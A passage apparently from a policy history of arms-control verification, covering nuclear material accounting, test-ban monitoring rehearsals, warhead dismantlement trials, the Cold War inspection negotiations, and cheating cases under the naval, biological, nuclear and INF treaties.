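Measurement errors grow with the amount of material. Suppose a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel, in 200 batches of 40 kg, and each measurement is off by about 1%, or 0.4 kg. If the errors are random, many of them cancel out, and the total error for the year is about 6 kg. But if a badly calibrated instrument reads 1% high every time, the errors add up to 80 kg. In practice a plant has both kinds of error. Analysts often assume an overall uncertainty of about 1% of the year's throughput for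 this kind of plant, which in this example is a standard deviation of 80 kg.

Inspectors then have to choose how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the alarm has to go off at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. For a 95% chance of detection, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above that:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

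That is enough plutonium for more than 30 bombs. If somebody took 8 kg, enough for one bomb, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody took anything. The accounts at this plant are therefore practically useless for detecting a theft of that size.

Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached much the same result in 1990 for a plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. The plant would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year containing about 0.9% plutonium, or 7.2 tonnes. With the same 1% uncertainty and one stocktaking a year, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 240 kg, again roughly 30 significant quantities. Miller concluded that accounting alone could not meet the IAEA's goal at a plant of that size.

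The method works much better at small plants. With 1% uncertainty, inspectors can reliably detect the loss of 8 kg as long as the plant handles no more than about 240 kg of plutonium a year. To do the same at the 8-tonne plant, they would have to reduce the uncertainty to 0.03%.

Inspectors can also take stock more often. If they closed the accounts every month, the plant would have handled only 667 kg in each period. One per cent of that is 6.7 kg, so they could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg within a month. This is a big improvement, but it is still nearly three significant quantities, and the figure excludes the error in measuring what is inside the pipes and tanks each time. Monthly accounting helps less against a thief who takes a little every month. The smallest detectable loss over a year falls from 263 kg to about 76 kg if the monthly errors are independent, but it hardly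 falls if they all come from the same badly calibrated instrument.

The IAEA also monitors the routes by which material could leave. Plutonium plants have thick walls and few exits, so inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras and radiation detectors at those exits. A thief then has to get past these as well as falsify the accounts. An accident at the Sellafield reprocessing plant in England illustrates how the two methods differ. In 2005 its operators discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel, probably for months, and that the liquid contained about 160 kg of plutonium. Accounting was slow to detect that this plutonium, equal to 20 significant quantities, was in the wrong place, but all of it had stayed in a sealed concrete cell beneath the pipe.

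Safeguards at large plants probably owe their credibility to containment and cameras, but nobody can calculate the detection probability of these measures the way Miller could for the accounts. If a camera fails for a weekend, the cause may be innocent, but inspectors can't go back to see what it missed.

Reconstructing old accounts is harder still. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It gave inspectors wide access, and they found no sign that it had kept anything back, but called their assessment "not free from uncertainty". The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, according to Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. They expect a similar exercise in the United States or Russia, which have made tens of thousands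 of weapons, to be much harder and perhaps to take several decades.

### Rehearsals

The test-ban network grew out of a long series of trials. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. In the group's first worldwide test, in 1984, 37 countries exchanged readings, such as wave arrival times, that their own analysts had taken from the recordings. This worked, but countries had to trust each other's readings, and analysts could not match many of the signals to any event. In the second test, in 1991, countries also exchanged the recordings themselves, so that others could check the readings. The third test began in 1995 and ran continuously, and the treaty's network developed from it. Coverage of the southern hemisphere was weak throughout. The tests showed that governments could pool their data, but they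 included no attempt to hide an explosion.

On-site inspection is harder to rehearse because it depends more on people. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes an imaginary inspection that American and Russian specialists worked through in the Russian town of Snezhinsk in October 1998. The CTBTO has since organised large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. The manager of the exercise in Jordan compared it to assembling a car from parts that engineers had tested separately. In Global Issues' *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014), he adds that inspectors interpret the treaty and the manual differently, which equipment tests would not reveal.

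The organisers of a nuclear test verification exercise in Namibia scheduled six weeks of work, brought in about 150 tonnes of equipment and invited outside evaluators, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Inspectors searched about 900 square kilometres for sites the organisers had planted, Hartman reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026). Other participants played the inspected state and the countries that had requested the inspection. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, including Russians. Floyd said in a Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), that planners working only on paper can't foresee everything.

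### Looking at a bomb without seeing it

The transparency-security trade-off is acute for nuclear warheads, because the object inspectors have to examine is itself a secret. In 1967, as part of a programme called Cloud Gap, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Pentagon ran a field test to find out whether foreign inspectors could confirm that the country was destroying real nuclear weapons. They had people play the inspectors at weapons plants in Texas, Colorado, Tennessee and Kentucky, where workers took apart dozens of weapons, some real and some fake. The organisers varied how much the inspectors could see and which instruments they could use.

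With little access, the inspectors were poor at telling real weapons from fakes. With more access they did better, but they also learned more classified information about how the weapons worked. This tradeoff was probably unavoidable with the methods of the time, because the weight, shape and radiation that distinguish a weapon from a fake are also clues to its design.

Britain and Norway looked for a way around this in a joint project from 2007 to 2015. In their main exercise, in 2009, they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played a non-nuclear state sending inspectors. Norway has no bombs, so a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The two countries also developed an "information barrier", a detector that measures an object's radiation but shows the inspectors only a green or red light. The light indicates whether the object meets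 an agreed description, such as containing weapons-grade plutonium.

The inspectors did fairly well at following an object through dismantlement, using seals, tags and photographs to check that nobody had swapped it for something else. They had more trouble at the start, because they could not be sure that the object the host declared to be a bomb really was one. A detector that shows a green light for a real bomb would help, but only if the inspectors trusted it. The host wants to examine the detector before and after use to make sure it doesn't record any secrets, and each examination gives the host a chance to tamper with it.

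Russia, the United States and the IAEA had met the same problem between 1996 and 2002, when they developed detectors of this kind for surplus weapons plutonium. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the end of that effort to a loss of political momentum as well as to open questions about how to authenticate the equipment. The information barrier is real progress compared with Cloud Gap because it replaces a choice between secrecy and proof with the engineering problem of making a machine trustworthy, which engineers have not fully solved.

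### A host that wants to cheat

All of these trials had hosts who wanted them to succeed. Britain and Norway are allies, and the organisers in Namibia put their evidence inside the area the inspectors would search. People can play an uncooperative government well, but they don't lose a war or their jobs if the inspectors find something. A government with a real secret could work where inspectors weren't looking, as Iraq did until 1991 while the IAEA concentrated on sites that states had declared.

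Known cases can't show how often a determined state would be caught cheating, because violations that nobody discovers can't be counted. The measured probabilities mostly concern physics, such as how often three stations will record an explosion of a given size. A state's chance of being caught also depends on where and when it tests and how large an explosion it chooses.

The 2012 committee had to guess how much risk a cheating state would take, and judged that it would accept at most a 10% chance of seismic detection. By the deterrence condition, that is about right for a state that expects the harm from punishment to be nine times the value of the test. If the state expected the harm only to equal the value, it would accept a 50% chance and could test a larger bomb. The committee's limits would then be too low, even with correct seismology.

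A government planning to cheat with a muffled test also has only two known earlier ones to learn from, and theoretical calculations have overestimated the muffling by a factor of roughly two to four. It can't find out how well its own cavity works without setting off an explosion there, which might reveal the cheating.

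## How governments decided how much verification was enough

Seismologists could estimate how large a secret test they might miss, but governments had to decide whether to accept that risk. In his SIPRI study, subtitled *How Much Is Enough?*, Krass concluded that the question has no objective answer because so much depends on how hostile and suspicious the parties are. For much of the nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, for example, the two sides argued about how often foreign inspectors could visit the Soviet Union.

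### Seven inspections or three

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed on a plan for a network of 170 monitoring stations, which they thought could detect 90% of underground explosions down to 5,000 tonnes of TNT. Some earthquakes would still look like explosions, so inspectors might have to visit the site and look for radioactive debris. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn while their diplomats negotiated.

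The scientific agreement lasted only a few months. In January 1959 the United States announced that, based on its latest underground tests, many more earthquakes than expected would be impossible to tell from bombs. Soviet delegates called this a diversion. They had a point, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake.

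Another American objection was better founded. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could muffle it. Eisenhower's science adviser told him in July 1959 that an explosion of 100,000 tonnes might look like one of 500 tonnes, and Eisenhower concluded that it appeared impossible to control underground tests. The Sterling test later confirmed that a cavity muffles an explosion, but by far less than the predicted factor of 200.

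American officials also disagreed about what inspectors had to accomplish. Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, said in March 1959 that the United States would have to accept an imperfect system, and that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". John McCone, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that this was a new idea. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system.

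Over the next four years the two sides' positions on annual inspections moved as follows:

| Date | Washington asked for | Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none from November |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Any agreed number | None |

The original American figure had some technical basis, since 20 visits would have covered about a fifth of the unidentified tremors that officials expected in the Soviet Union each year. By February 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, put the number of suspicious events at about 60, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). Inspecting a fifth of those would have taken 12 visits, but McNamara thought that six, or eight to ten, would be enough to prevent a significant test. Better seismology therefore explains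 only part of the fall from 20, although the two counts may not have covered quite the same events.

Suppose there were 60 suspicious events a year, and that inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a bomb. A single secret test would have a 5% chance of discovery with three visits and a 12% chance with seven. For a series of five tests, the chances would be about 23% and 47%. By the deterrence condition, three visits would deter a single test only if Moscow thought the harm from getting caught was at least 19 times the benefit of the test. With seven visits, the harm would have to be about eight times the benefit. Seismologists could not determine which figure was closer to the Kremlin's view.

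William Foster, the chief American negotiator, more or less admitted this in January 1963. His Soviet counterpart, Nikolai Fedorenko, asked how many inspections Washington would give up in return for automatic seismic stations. Foster doubted there was an exact formula and said political judgments came into play, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Fedorenko replied that Washington had already halved its demand, and that this showed the old number had no foundation. Foster had one good argument against three visits a year. The inspectors would have to save one until almost the end of the year, leaving only two for the months before. Dresher had analysed the same problem a year earlier, in his game where the state keeps count of the inspector's remaining visits.

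Both governments used the uncertainty to support what they already wanted. When American research corrected the earthquake estimates, Washington concluded that it needed fewer inspections and Moscow concluded that none were necessary. Nikita Khrushchev had argued in 1959 that even a small number of inspections would have a "sobering effect" on a potential cheat. By January 1963 he was telling Kennedy that he had conceded two or three inspections only for the sake of agreement (note to Kennedy, 1963, in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*).

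Khrushchev also thought the inspectors would be spies. He had some reason to think so, since American officials had discussed how useful it would be to have "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

A misunderstanding made things worse. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to settle for two to four inspections, so he may have thought he was accepting an American proposal. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

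The two sides were closer on the number of inspections than they knew. Krass reports that Washington publicly demanded seven but had a secret fallback of six, while Burr and Montford found that Kennedy had authorised Foster to settle at five. But the two sides had not agreed on how large an area inspectors could search, who would be on the teams, or how many automatic stations to install, so a compromise on four inspections might still not have produced a treaty.

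It would also have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, doubted that anyone could verify the ban, but they also wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. Better inspection could not have removed that second objection. McNamara thought they should compare the risks of a treaty with the risks of having none, which he believed were greater.

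On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor from outside the other's territory. They finished the treaty within two weeks, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. It benefited public health by ending the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but both countries continued testing underground.

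### From "adequate" to "effective"

The next negotiations, on long-range missiles, began with the same dispute. According to *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), the United States was privately ready by mid-1968 to do without close inspection, but it kept demanding inspectors until Moscow flatly refused in 1970. After that, the United States relied on satellites and other national technical means. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, points out that the SALT agreements limited launchers rather than warheads because nobody could count warheads without on-site inspection.

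President Nixon told his negotiators that any agreement had to be "adequately verifiable". Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, this meant that American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the United States to respond. Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law in 1977. The House of Representatives had preferred "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

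Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, defended SALT II by arguing that the Soviet Union was in a "double bind". Small-scale cheating would gain it too little to justify the political risk, and the United States would notice large-scale cheating in time to respond. This argument is persuasive when both sides have thousands of weapons. It is much weaker for threshold harm, because even a violation small enough to hide may matter.

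One senator asked Brown how his wife would feel if he told her he was "adequately faithful". Brown said that would depend on the alternative. Krass took the answer seriously because the alternative to an imperfectly verified treaty was usually no treaty.

Even Brown thought the military test was too lenient to be politically acceptable. Under one proposal for ending the production of bomb material, verification would be adequate if it could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That amount, produced at 1% a year, might not upset the balance of power, but it would be enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown expected any president who defended such a standard to end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

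The Senate had doubts about how well the United States could monitor SALT II, as well as about the treaty's wording. The United States had lost its listening posts in Iran in the 1979 revolution, and the Soviet Union was encrypting some of the signals its missiles sent during tests. Both made it harder to check compliance with the treaty's limits on new missiles. Carter set ratification aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the Senate never voted on whether the remaining monitoring was good enough.

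The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Dewey calls this a stricter test that emphasized on-site inspection more, and argues that the old approach had wrongly assumed the risk of detection would deter cheating. His best example is a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, a location the 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow. American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody had thought to look there. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

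Krass thought the new word did little more than mark a break with earlier presidents. The definition that Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms-control adviser, gave the Senate in 1988 largely supports him. Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Only the requirement to deny the benefit goes beyond the wording of the 1970s, and Brown would probably have said that an effective response already included it.

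The official threshold hardly changed between the two administrations, but the Reagan administration wanted more evidence that nobody had crossed it. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms-control director, wanted to decide which weapons mattered and then demand whatever inspection they required, instead of limiting only the weapons satellites could see. He also wanted agreements that left fewer ambiguous cases. Some officials considered even trivial violations important, since a government that tolerated them might seem unwilling to enforce anything. This approach requires much more monitoring and produces more false alarms.

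### Moscow accepts inspectors

Reagan's demand for on-site inspection became a practical problem once the Soviet Union began to accept it. In 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviets agreed to on-site inspection of military exercises in Europe. The following year they were negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a ban on American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States proposed very broad inspection rights, including short-notice visits to all the facilities covered. Soviet negotiators then wanted similar access to American factories and bases.

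Former CIA director William Colby had seen the difficulty years earlier. Krass recalls him doubting that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. By 1987, American intelligence agencies, military contractors and allied governments all had places they didn't want Soviet officers to see. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, acknowledged that inspection looked harder the more officials thought about applying it to the United States.

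On 24 August 1987 the United States reduced its verification demands. According to Dewey, it now asked for short-notice inspections at only a handful of preselected sites and dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of certain factories and storage sites. One reason was to protect secrets at American sites. Another was that Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate the missiles worldwide instead of letting each side keep a hundred warheads on them, so inspectors would no longer have to tell permitted missiles from extra ones.

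The final treaty still gave inspectors far more access than any earlier agreement between the two countries. They could check the declared numbers, watch missiles being destroyed, and make short-notice visits to listed sites for 13 years. Each side could also station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. But neither side could demand to search an unlisted building, where a careful cheat would be most likely to hide a missile. The Senate accepted this gap when it approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

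### The Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton had less success with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Approval required 67 votes.

Supporters argued that the treaty would preserve an American advantage. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before stopping in 1992, so it had more data than anyone else and little wish to resume testing. Supporters also doubted that a country that cheated could learn much from tests small enough to hide. The treaty would provide foreign monitoring stations and a right to request inspections, which the United States couldn't obtain alone.

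Opponents worried that Russia might continue tests too small to detect while the United States obeyed the ban strictly. They also doubted that computer simulations and laboratory experiments could keep American warheads reliable indefinitely. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who had supported earlier arms-control treaties, voted against this one because he thought its verification was weak and the programme for maintaining warheads without tests was unproven.

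By Nitze's definition, supporters had the better case on verification, and the National Research Council's 2012 findings on hidden tests later strengthened it. But opponents were right that a ban on all tests could not be fully verified. They also worried about ageing warheads, a concern that would have remained even with perfect monitoring. Politics also affected the timing of the vote, which Republican leaders scheduled at short notice. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone it, which suggests that some who voted no had wanted more time.

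### The protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained why the United States had accepted this. It conceded that violations would be hard to detect, but thought biological weapons were of doubtful use and would not significantly affect the balance between nuclear powers (quoted in Krass). The government could tolerate poor verification because it thought undetected cheating would do little harm.

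By the 1990s governments were more worried about biological weapons, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent over six years negotiating a protocol to strengthen it. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. It would also have allowed members to request investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes.

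Mahley argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats while putting commercial and defence secrets at risk. Both objections can be true of the same visit, even though the first implies too little inspection and the second too much. An inspector might learn a valuable production method from a drug company's fermenters without learning whether anyone has ever used them to make a weapon.

Supporters, including the European Union, thought that declarations and visits would make it harder to hide a weapons programme inside a legal factory, and that investigations would give governments a better option than public accusations. They did not think the protocol could prove compliance. They could also point out that American negotiators now called the visits inadequate after helping to weaken them, partly to protect the drug industry.

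In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on a secret American project that both sides could cite. The Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to find out how easily others could do the same. The project supported the view that inspectors would have trouble finding such a plant. It also showed that the United States was doing biodefence work that other countries might reasonably want to ask about.

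The United States was right about the draft's limits, but it offered no binding inspection system as an alternative. That December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention still had no inspectors.

### Objections that better inspection could not answer

Many supporters of arms control have suspected that demands for perfect verification are a way to block treaties, and in several cases the record supports them. During the first missile talks, Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith later wrote that Nixon must have known Moscow was very unlikely to accept. Krass also cites an analysis of Reagan's policy on anti-satellite weapons, which found that many officials who called a ban unverifiable opposed the idea itself.

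Leaders of the nuclear weapons laboratories argued for decades that a test ban was unverifiable, and Krass says they encouraged research into ways of evading one. But a scientist at the Livermore laboratory wrote an article opposing the ban on other grounds, without mentioning verification. The laboratories plainly had an interest in continuing to test, but they were right about muffled explosions, and negotiators would have been foolish to ignore the idea because of who had suggested it.

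In the 1940s and 1950s Moscow delayed in its own way, usually by insisting that states agree to disarm before discussing how to check on one another. It often combined this with calls for complete disarmament that nobody expected to succeed. Washington didn't always welcome Soviet concessions. In May 1955 the Soviet delegation accepted inspection posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields from the first stage of disarmament. American diplomats called this progress, but their government broke off the talks and later withdrew its earlier proposals.

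One way to judge an objection about verification is to ask whether the critic would accept the treaty if inspectors could see everything. The Joint Chiefs would probably still have opposed a complete test ban in 1963, because they wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration does better by this standard on the INF Treaty. Some of its officials had expected Moscow to reject both the ban and the inspections, but when Moscow agreed to them, Reagan signed the treaty.

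The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argued in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that disputes like these are neither purely technical nor simply a cover for hostility to treaties. In her account, governments have to find terms that satisfy both cautious people at home and the rival state, though these groups disagree about what verification is for. Supporters of a treaty often add inspections to win over doubters at home, which can make the treaty unacceptable abroad. Kennedy had this problem in 1963. He was willing to go down to five inspections, but Khrushchev and two-thirds of the Senate may not have both accepted any number.

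## What past treaties restrained and what they missed

Governments debating a new treaty have to guess how much cheating its inspectors would miss. For older treaties, defectors, wars and opened archives have since partly revealed how much was missed. The five treaties in this section range from a naval agreement with no inspectors to a chemical weapons ban with a permanent inspectorate.

| Treaty | What it restricted | Who checked | Main known cheating | Delay before others knew |
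|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Large warships of five navies | Attachés and spies | Ships 10–20% over the weight limit | Often several years |
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | All biological weapons | Nobody | A Soviet programme at about 50 sites | 4 years to the first strong evidence, 14 to an insider's account |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | The spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA inspectors | Iraq's secret programme of the 1980s | About 10 years |
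| INF Treaty (in force 1988) | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Each other's inspectors until 2001, and satellites | Perhaps 100 Russian cruise missiles | About 6 years to a public accusation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | All chemical weapons | International inspectors | Syrian gas attacks, Russian nerve agents | Months for Syria, about 20 years for Russia |

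### Battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning more battleships than they could comfortably pay for. Japan's navy was taking about a third of the national budget. At a conference in Washington that November, the American Secretary of State proposed scrapping 66 battleships and battlecruisers, finished or half-built, totaling about 1.9 million tons. Five countries signed a treaty in February 1922 that kept most of this plan. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of these ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of this kind could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions no country could start one for ten years.

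Each government told the others when it laid down a ship and how much the ship would displace, and naval attachés and spies watched the shipyards. This was enough to count battleships, and nobody built one in secret. The United States completed no battleship between December 1923 and April 1941, partly because a second treaty, in 1930, extended the pause to the end of 1936.

Weight was harder to check, since an 11,000-ton cruiser looks much like a 10,000-ton one. Japan's Myōkō-class cruisers were roughly 1,000 tons over the limit, and Italy's Zara class exceeded it by more. The British got a good look at one of the Italian ships only in 1936, nearly five years after it entered service, when an explosion on board forced it into Gibraltar for repairs. Italy also laid down two battleships in 1934 that ultimately weighed about 40,000 tons each. These violations gave the ships somewhat better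 armour but didn't change the balance between the fleets. Legal shipbuilding mattered more, because the 1922 treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Navies shifted their competition to cruisers until the 1930 treaty capped those too.

In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty. In November 1937 it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. No treaty then barred Japan from building such a ship, but its designers had started work while one still did. Japan hid the ship's size so well that American intelligence was still underestimating it during the war.

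The best alternative explanation for the restraint is cost. Congress was reluctant to pay for the American programme, and Britain had heavy war debts, so both would probably have built less than they planned even without the treaty. But each would have found it hard to stop while the others continued, and the treaty let them stop together. The limits also seem to have held Britain back, because it laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after they expired. Germany and Japan had given it good reasons to rearm by then, but those reasons don't explain the date. A lack of military value explains little of the restraint, because most admirals in 1922 still thought battleships decided wars.

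### The Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest case for defenders of weakly verified bans because the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, violated it on an enormous scale from the start.

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* places the decision amid protests at home and abroad over American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. His advisers also thought that germs added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that an American programme might teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone. Moscow opposed it until 1971 and then helped to draft it, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons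 Program of the Soviet Union*.

At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build up a large programme based on the newest biotechnology (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The programme had five military laboratories and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how these worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce run to about 60,000. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that a single plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war threatened.

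The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air and at least 66 people died. A Russian magazine reported an explosion there that November, and Western agencies picked up the story. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that in June 1980 officials told residents the cause was contaminated meat from illegal market stalls, and that more than 100 stray dogs and other animals died in the cull that followed. It also reports that Moscow refused to let independent scientists investigate. Some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

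The full extent of the programme became known only after people who had worked in it defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Using Pasechnik's information, American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw test chambers and production equipment that made little sense for vaccines, though their hosts denied everything. So inspectors could find evidence of a biological programme once somebody had told them where to look.

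Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the Sverdlovsk accident in 1992 and ordered the programme to stop, but it is uncertain whether all of it did. The United States and Britain were still challenging Moscow about it in 1993. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, raises the question of what became of the work at Defence Ministry laboratories that Western experts had never managed to visit. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the old programme Russia dismantled. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive biological programme.

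The responsible countries stopped and the one that ignored the treaty got the weapons, which on its face is what Merkle predicted for an imperfect ban. Even the American decision to stop can't be credited to the treaty, because it came first. Some Soviet officials may also have thought they were only keeping up. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, American intelligence ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied a secret American programme. The two historians call it "a horrendous mistake" because it may have fed a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. A credible inspection system might have corrected that belief, though Moscow had other reasons for wanting the weapons and probably would not have admitted inspectors.

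But the catastrophe his argument assumes didn't follow. Nobody has shown that the Soviet Union used germ weapons against another country after joining the treaty, and American nuclear weapons gave it a strong reason not to. American germ weapons would have added little to that deterrent, so the United States lost little by giving them up.

The undetected cheating still put people at risk, because Soviet scientists developed strains of plague and anthrax that resist common antibiotics, and Western governments that didn't know about them had no reason to prepare. Deterrence also protected people only because there was a gap between building the weapon and using it. If the harm had come as soon as the weapon was built, as with threshold harm, a ban this weak would have failed completely.

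### Iraq's calutrons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and required its other members to accept IAEA inspections. Under agreements the IAEA drew up in the early 1970s, inspectors mostly checked the material a country had declared. Iraq joined early and declared its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, which inspectors visited about twice a year. In the 1980s Iraq built a secret bomb programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

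Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium. The most advanced used calutrons, huge magnets that separate isotopes, which the United States had abandoned after the Second World War because they were inefficient. Few people were looking for them. Satellites did no better than inspectors. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study that the US Air Force commissioned, found that the American target list at the start of the war in January 1991 included only two nuclear sites, whereas UN inspectors eventually found more than twenty. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over a team of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with calutron parts.

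Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had gone on for roughly ten years, and the country was probably within a few years of a bomb. Inspectors got the access they needed only after Iraq lost a war. They then dismantled the programme within a few years, although the United States remained unconvinced that they had.

IAEA inspectors also began to take dust samples, which can reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium or plutonium, and to use intelligence from member states. In 1992 North Korea told inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires states to declare much more of their nuclear industry and gives inspectors access to more places. More than 140 states now have one in force, but it is voluntary, so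 a state that plans to cheat can decline to sign.

Inspectors have usually needed a tip to find secret nuclear work. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Western agencies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003, and Israeli intelligence found a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Detection didn't always resolve the problem, either. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its first bomb three years later. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, inspectors could no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

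Even so, far fewer countries have the bomb than people once expected. Kennedy worried in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only country to have left it. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

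This record has several other explanations. Bombs are expensive and difficult to make, most countries have no enemy that would justify one, and many live under American protection. The superpowers also had their own reasons for limiting the number of nuclear states. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who thought that the arms-control treaties of the period served a shared superpower interest in "the existing distribution of power". South Korea shows how hard these causes are to separate. In the mid-1970s it was trying to buy a plant for extracting plutonium, and the United States made clear that their alliance was at risk. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and dropped the purchase soon afterwards. American pressure mattered most, but the treaty gave Washington something definite to demand and inspectors a way to check it later.

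### Missiles destroyed, and one that came back

By June 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet, as inspectors watched. No other treaty in the table required rivals to give up so many modern weapons so quickly, and there is no good evidence that either side kept any back.

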